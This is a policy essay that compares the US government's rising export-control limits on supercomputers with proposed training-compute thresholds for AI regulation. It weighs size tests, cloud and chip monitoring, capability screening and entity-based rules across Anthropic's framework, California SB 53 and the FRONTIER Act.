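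The limit rose almost a thousandfold in less than eleven years. The first two figures in the table come from Goodman and colleagues. Those for 1996 come from *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. The later figures come from two Bureau of Export Administration documents, *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), and two White House statements, *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) and *President Changes Export Controls on Computers* (2002). The figures from 1996 onward are for a group of countries that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

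| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | To replace a list of named machines with a general definition |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | To promote exports and keep up with technology |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Faster machines were becoming too common to control |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers | Widely available hardware was improving faster than policy |
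| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Continuing progress in the computer industry |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Unskilled people could link uncontrolled computers to reach this speed |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers this fast would soon be widely available |

The table leaves out an increase in the limit in February 2000, when President Clinton also described plans for reviews every six months in his *Statement By The President* (2000). More frequent reviews kept the limit closer to the market, but they didn't establish whether it still served a military purpose.

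### How the limit lost its purpose

GAO at first thought the government had relaxed the limit on too little evidence. It reported in 1998 that Goodman and colleagues had not shown that the machines were uncontrollable. For example, they suggested that officials would lose track of a model once its makers had sold anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. GAO also found that Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions.

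The Defense Department had not studied what hostile countries could do with faster machines before the 1996 change. Export licences then fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Companies exported several machines without a licence, and 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

By the end of 2000, GAO was instead objecting that people could link ordinary computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000 (*System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, 2000). Raising the limit would not have solved this, because experts no longer considered MTOPS a valid measure of what a computer could do.

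The Clinton administration largely agreed, concluding in January 2001 that no effective way to control computer hardware remained. It said it would prefer to remove most of the controls. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), an official equated the new limit of 85,000 MTOPS with 32 Pentium III processors, a common chip in personal computers. The administration planned to concentrate instead on specialised military software, which was harder to replace than a computer because it took years of expertise to write and often depended on classified data.

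Congress had required a limit in MTOPS, so the next administration raised it again. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten companies named in the official justification made the servers that were supposed to be widely available. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials said the limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on the computers' military uses.

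The government had thus stopped trying to cover the uses it had introduced the limit for. A 2001 Energy Department report, cited by GAO, had found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would help Chinese nuclear weapons designers, yet the limit was soon 19 times as high. It is unclear how much security was lost, because the studies Congress had ordered on the question were unfinished. Some had been lost long before, since a country building its first, simple nuclear weapon could do the calculations on a personal computer.

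The disagreement about clusters never fully ended. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that clusters had made control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis had found that they did not match a purpose-built machine. Running a cluster was also harder than building one. People can likewise agree that decentralised AI training works and still disagree about how much it achieves.

### What carries over to AI training

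The supercomputer framework is useful for AI if L becomes the largest training run a developer can complete unnoticed and U the smallest run that produces a dangerous capability. U falls by the efficiency factor g each year. L rises by a factor h as computation gets cheaper and it becomes easier to spread training over many sites. A falling threshold stops being enforceable when the two meet, after t* years:

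t* = ln(U0 / L0) / ln(g × h)

Suppose the dangerous capability initially needs 10^26 FLOP (U0) and a run of 10^24 FLOP can go unnoticed (L0). If efficiency triples each year and cheaper computation raises L by a factor of 1.4 each year, the gap closes after about 3.2 years, or about 2.2 if efficiency improves sixfold each year. Both starting values are guesses, but lowering L0 to 10^23 would add only about a year and a half at the threefold rate.

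A rising threshold avoids this problem by exempting the runs that nobody can see. But it can also exempt the activity that the rule was meant to control. The 2002 export limit was probably easier to enforce than a lower one would have been, but most of the military uses it was meant to prevent no longer required a licence.

The comparison is imperfect, and several differences favour AI regulation. Under the export rules, a company could lawfully sell many slow machines to a buyer who then linked them. A training threshold counts the whole run wherever it takes place, so splitting the run may hide it but doesn't make it legal, and an employee can still report it as an offence. Developers also have to train again for each new model, so a regulator has more than one chance to notice, whereas an exported computer could serve its buyer for years.

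Export controls and reporting laws also have different purposes. An export licence failed if the wrong country got the computer, but a reporting law can be useful even if it misses some developers. The supercomputer case is therefore strong evidence against relying on a ban with a very low threshold to stop anyone from getting a capability, but weaker evidence against requiring small developers to report.

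### Rules for cloud companies and chip sellers

Supporters of a falling threshold can reply that a regulator could regulate the few companies that supply small developers' compute instead of finding every developer. Renting makes sense for most small developers because, at the prices MIRI gives, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, while buying the 116 H100s in the table above would cost about $3.6 million. If they rent, cloud companies' records would show how much compute each customer could have used.

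Dean Ball described two American proposals of this kind in Hyperdimensional in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have required data centres to identify customers who rented enough computation to train a covered model. The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for large models that could help with cyberattacks. Neither would have applied to every customer, because checking them all would be a huge burden. Ball objected that developers could stay below the threshold by dividing their work among several data centres.

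Cloud companies could report smaller rentals to a regulator, which could add them up. But the smaller the rentals, the more ordinary customers the regulator has to watch. Renting a single H100 for 100 days would be enough to reach a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so at that threshold cloud companies would have to monitor nearly everyone who trains a model. Developers could still use a cloud company in a country with no such rule.

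Regulating chip sales would also reach developers who buy their own hardware. MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would do this. Rahman suggests tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, protecting whistleblowers, and registering clusters that have a lot of memory or computing power. These measures work best for new chips, since regulators would first have to find out who owns the millions already sold. Kryś and colleagues note that export controls would remain relevant even if training became less centralised. They can limit how many chips a foreign developer has, but they can't stop it from learning to do more with those chips.

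Checking how people use the chips is harder than recording who bought them. American officials were supposed to visit exported supercomputers, but in 2002 the GAO reported that more than 700 checks were outstanding and that China's government decided when officials could visit computers there. A visit confirmed where a machine was, but not what it was calculating. A regulator inspecting data centres in its own country would have much better access, but it would need usage records as well as a count of the chips.

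Ball fears that strict control would push AI development out of sight, much as prohibition did to the drug trade. A ban or a slow approval process is more likely to do this than a short form that a cloud company could help its customers complete.

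## Designs that combine the two rules or add other tests

Much of the dispute arises because legislators use one compute threshold both to find models that may be dangerous and to decide which developers can bear expensive duties. They could separate these purposes by setting a second compute threshold, adding a test of the developer's size, or using capability tests to decide which duties apply. They could also regulate large companies instead of individual models.

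### Two compute thresholds

In the simplest design, heavy duties such as outside evaluation apply above a threshold that rises with the largest training run. Light duties such as notification apply above a lower threshold, which is either fixed or falls with efficiency. Combining the two earlier formulas, a developer that trains a model with C FLOP has:

- full duties if C ≥ F(t) / 10^k
- a duty to notify if T0 / g^t ≤ C < F(t) / 10^k
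- no duties if C is lower still

The band between the thresholds widens quickly. In the earlier three-year example, efficiency tripled each year and the largest run grew fivefold, so the band would widen 15-fold a year. If both thresholds started at 10^26 FLOP, they would be more than 3,000 times apart after three years. By that example's rough count, about 15 new models a year would then carry full duties, and about 55, but possibly several hundred, would need only a notice.

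A legislator could put off estimating g by fixing the lower threshold at 10^25 FLOP from the start. A threshold that began at 10^26 and fell threefold a year would take about 25 months to reach that level. At MIRI's median estimate of a 16-fold yearly gain, it would take only ten months, so the legislator would need to review the fixed threshold early.

This design requires testing of the leading developers' models while only they have a new dangerous capability. Later, the regulator learns which other developers might have it, but nobody has to test their models. With the upper threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall into the notification band within about a year.

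A power to call in individual models would partly fill this gap. If tests of the leading models showed that a capability was dangerous, the regulator could use its register to identify the followers most likely to have it and order the same tests for them. The European Commission's power to designate individual models is a precedent. The notice would have to arrive before release, because a test order achieves little once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

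Supporters of a falling threshold give up more under this design. Those who fear that one careless developer could cause a catastrophe want safeguards at every developer with the capability, but the lower tier only requires developers to register. Supporters of a rising threshold only have to accept that small firms register. They may worry more that a later legislature could add duties to the lower tier once the register existed.

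### Anthropic's size test

A size test exempts small developers directly, whatever their models can do. Anthropic (2026) proposed one in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations written mainly for the US federal government. A developer would come under the rules only if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

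The revenue figure would follow inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect their models from theft and regularly engage an independent evaluator.

Lowering the compute threshold from California's 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 probably adds few developers, because the size test excludes most of the smaller companies that the change would otherwise reach. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research would pass 10^25 if it put more than 0.7% of that into its largest run, and 10^26 if it put in more than 7%. Most companies that meet the size test would therefore probably cross both thresholds, while a start-up that spends $7 million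 on a run falls far short of the size test.

Anthropic's lower compute threshold covers more models than California's. GPT-5, for example, falls between the two on a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An advantage of combining a compute threshold with an exemption for small firms is that legislators can set the threshold low enough to cover such a model.

Anthropic says that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall, which is the premise of the case for a falling threshold, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. But lowering the compute threshold further would not bring in small firms while the size test remains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal, says the rules "should apply only" to developers that meet both the compute and size tests. A small company that reached a dangerous capability with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would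 not even have to send a notice.

To address that danger, the second half of Anthropic's framework recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and hardening widely used software. These measures work wherever a capability comes from, and they resemble the preparations Toner wants governments to make during an adaptation buffer. Anthropic admits that its plans for resilience against loss of control are less developed, so exempting small firms leaves the largest gap there.

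Supporters of a falling threshold therefore get the threshold they want, but without most of its effect. They might still accept this if they think the leading laboratories will be the main source of danger for the next few years.

### David Sacks and the 10^25 threshold

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that such rules would burden small developers. In a September 2026 post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they needed evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier". On 17 October, he said some ideas in Anthropic's draft federal bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big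 Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so rules meant for advanced AI would also apply to developers of much weaker systems. He argued that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily and would gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

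The objection is partly right about a law with only a compute threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If developers averaged as many models each as on Epoch AI's list, those 165 would come from about 60 developers. That is far more than the leading laboratories, but far short of most of Silicon Valley.

The June size test removes most of the objection, because a small developer would have no duties however much compute it used. The objection still applies to start-ups that eventually outgrow the exemption. A start-up with $20 million in AI revenue that tripled its sales every year would pass $500 million in about three years, and by then it would be a large company. If compliance cost it $5 million a year, an invented but fairly generous figure, that would be 1% of its revenue.

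It is unclear whether Anthropic still proposes the size test. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a 5 November note by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the test to the June framework and does not list it among the bill's provisions. The note calls the bill an early, private draft. If the draft has only a compute threshold, Sacks is right that it reaches well beyond the leaders.

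Reports of Amodei's essay do not settle the matter either. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) and Infocom, a Greek news site, both describe the essay's five rules without mentioning a compute or size threshold. The rules would include independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a highly capable new model to improve future ones. Small firms would struggle to meet either requirement, so Amodei probably kept the exemption. Anthropic also praised California's SB 53 for exempting start-ups and smaller companies when it endorsed the bill.

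The closest thing to an official reply to critics of the draft came in October, before Sacks's latest statement, from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Mowshowitz quotes him on what he saw as the four main criticisms, which concerned the override of state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether Anthropic had learned enough from the summer's incidents. He did not include the compute threshold. The simplest reply to Sacks would be to write the size test into the bill.

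### How the size tests differ

California, Illinois and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, combine a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a size test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures size over the previous 36 months and counts a developer's affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the test by splitting itself up.

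| Rule | Size test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, heaviest duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| Illinois SB 315, heaviest duties | The same | From 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The same |
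| Anthropic's framework | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Proposal; related bill in private draft |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* gives the Act's committee status. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the Act's three tiers of duties. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A large developer would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A very large one would have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety practices continuously. This resembles the tiered design with two compute thresholds, except that money separates the tiers.

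Small differences in wording change who is covered, as four invented developers show. The third has spent at the given rate for three years.

| Developer | California and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with $10 billion in AI revenue, whose largest model used 7 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties | Full duties |
| Research laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Full duties |
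| Oil company with $100 billion in revenue, none of it from AI, that spends $400 million a year on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 | Heaviest duties | Middle tier | No duties |
| Start-up with $30 million in revenue that spends $50 million a year on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | No duties |

The most worrying case is a research laboratory with rich investors, which could train some of the most capable models in the world for years before selling anything. Anthropic's test would cover it because spending alone is enough, but the FRONTIER Act would not because it also requires revenue. Replacing "and" with "or" in the Act, so that either spending or revenue was enough, would bring the laboratory under it.

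Tests based on past revenue have a similar flaw. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz points it out in another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their models down. The bill's test uses the revenue a model has already earned, so every new model would start out exempt, although he considers the first day the most dangerous. He expects the sponsors to correct this by counting expected revenue or the company's total revenue.

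All three tests in the second table exempt the start-up, even if its model is dangerous.

### Who could move the FRONTIER Act's thresholds

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the Act's compute and size thresholds at least every two years. The official could "increase" them by regulation but not lower them. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

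This is hard to reconcile with the instructions for the review. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. If better methods reduced the compute needed for a dangerous capability to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the instructions would call for a lower threshold, which only Congress could enact.

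Some defenders of open-weight models nevertheless fear that the thresholds could be lowered. The first analysis of the bill that Mowshowitz saw accepted that it would not kill open source, but called it awful because "the regulator could move the thresholds". That objection is mistaken for the bill as introduced, because the official could only raise the thresholds, which would free developers from duties. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, reads the clause the same way.

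Open-weight developers have better grounds for concern about two other provisions. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any model above 10^26 FLOP that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer. The bill also adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. If someone published the weights of a model above 10^26 FLOP, a start-up that fine-tuned it might count as a frontier developer, though only in the lowest tier. If Anthropic's draft counts compute the same way, starts at 10^25 FLOP and has no test of developer size, Sacks's warning about Silicon Valley would be much more accurate.

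Mowshowitz answers supporters of open-weight models that a bill cannot both deal with catastrophic risk and guarantee that anyone may publish any model. This is a persuasive argument for the emergency power, but a weaker one for requiring paperwork from a start-up that makes minor changes to a public model.

The Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's legislators left open the possibility of a later law for smaller developers or models behind the frontier, and the Act would probably block much of it. Because it combines these limits on states with thresholds that officials can only raise, the Act clearly favors supporters of a rising threshold. According to Infocom, Amodei asks instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed in his November essay, which would let a state cover firms that a federal size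 test exempts.

Even raising the thresholds would require a working office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have written the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. According to the LessWrong post, that draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and authorises no money, so the thresholds might stay where they are.

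### Letting test results decide the duties

Under a third design, a compute threshold determines only whose models must be tested, and the test results determine the duties. LawAI, a legal research institute, commented on the draft of California's frontier AI report, calling compute an "excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. It suggests judging any definition by whether it tracks risk, is hard to evade, is clear and can be changed. Compute does best on clarity, while capability tests track risk more closely but are easier to evade.

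An early version of California's SB 1047 combined a fixed compute threshold with a performance test. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a forum post on the bill, that version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model trained with less that its developer expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that amount. The second condition worked like a falling threshold without requiring anyone to agree on g. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained in 2026 would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to match the 2024 standard and come under the bill.

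A developer could then claim an exemption by determining that its model was not capable of causing massive harm. This partly satisfied both camps, because the bill covered capable models even as they needed less compute to train, and harmless models could be exempted. But developers assessed their own models and had to predict their performance before training. Legislators later removed the exemption, which, according to the post, made the bill more costly without improving safety.

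The price of a full evaluation is the main obstacle to using such a filter on small developers, but a regulator could start with a cheap screening test. In UK AISI's cyber tests, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost at most about $85 in compute, so ten attempts would cost less than $1,000. Only models that did well would need the full evaluation. The regulator would have to build and maintain the tests, and biology has no equally cheap substitute for laboratory work.

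Screening would miss any dangerous model that fell below the filter or that the tests wrongly cleared. Kumar and Manning's medians imply that 40 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2027. If four of them were dangerous, tests that caught 80% of dangerous models would still clear about one. A cleared model may later become more capable through fine-tuning or better tools, so the developer would have to repeat the tests after major changes.

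Anthropic's framework requires the large developers it covers to publish new test results when they release a model that is materially more capable in a dangerous field than any they have released before, or one with weaker safeguards. If an evaluator finds a significant catastrophic risk, the developer could be fined or banned from releasing the model. To discourage companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

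The level of danger that triggers action matters as much as who is tested, because a law could require testing for hundreds of developers and still let officials act on almost none of the results. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government ask a judge to block a model only if it could soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz objects that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met a threshold that high.

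Supporters of a rising threshold give up more under this design if the filter is low, because many small firms would need to have their models tested. Supporters of a falling threshold would have to accept that models passing an imperfect test avoid the full set of duties. The two sides would still disagree about where to set the filter, but a mistake would do less harm, because a harmless model caught by the filter would face a screening test instead of the full duties.

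### Regulating large companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes dropping the compute threshold and regulating the companies that build the most powerful systems. A law might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation. American law already treats banks and insurers in a similar way, because their products change too fast for rules about each one.

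They argue first that a single model is the wrong thing to measure. Developers now build systems from several models and other software, and what a system can do depends on these additions and on the computation used to run it. A training compute threshold doesn't account for these factors, and officials would struggle to keep it up to date. Their example is SB 1047, which needed a cost test, added later, to exclude models behind the frontier.

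Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A company may fail to protect the secret methods behind its next system, or an employee may sabotage the software meant to keep its models under control. A regulator that supervises the whole company can look into both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that the main task for now is to learn how serious the risks are, and that the place to learn this is the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

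This design avoids most of the measurement problems of compute thresholds. Nobody has to estimate g or find out the size of a rival's training run, and a company cannot escape the law by training more efficiently. But spending is hard to measure when a company has many businesses and must decide which costs count as AI. The FRONTIER Act counts a broad range of costs, including training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for them.

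Legislators who wanted to cover only the frontier would also have to keep raising a fixed dollar threshold. As the industry grows, more companies would spend $1 billion a year, including some well behind the leaders.

The serious weakness of a law that covers only large companies is that it would miss a small firm with a dangerous model. CNAS estimates that the price of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million by 2031, and the law would not cover the company that built it then. The problem could arrive sooner. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 within five months, with a final training run that would cost about $4 million at MIRI's rough price. DeepSeek must have spent much more than that in total, but a firm that copied from existing open-weight models might not need to.

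Counting users instead of spending would make this worse. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. That suits harms that grow with the number of users, but it would miss a very capable model that a company keeps for its own use. It would also miss a model that few people use, even though a criminal could do harm with a single copy.

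Ball and Ramakrishnan describe their proposal as one for the risks of the most advanced systems, and they accept that rules about models and uses also have some role. For that purpose, their proposal may well work better than a compute threshold. But supporters of a falling threshold would give up more under it than under any of the other designs, because no one could lower the law's threshold to reach a small developer with a dangerous model without also covering every other company of its size.
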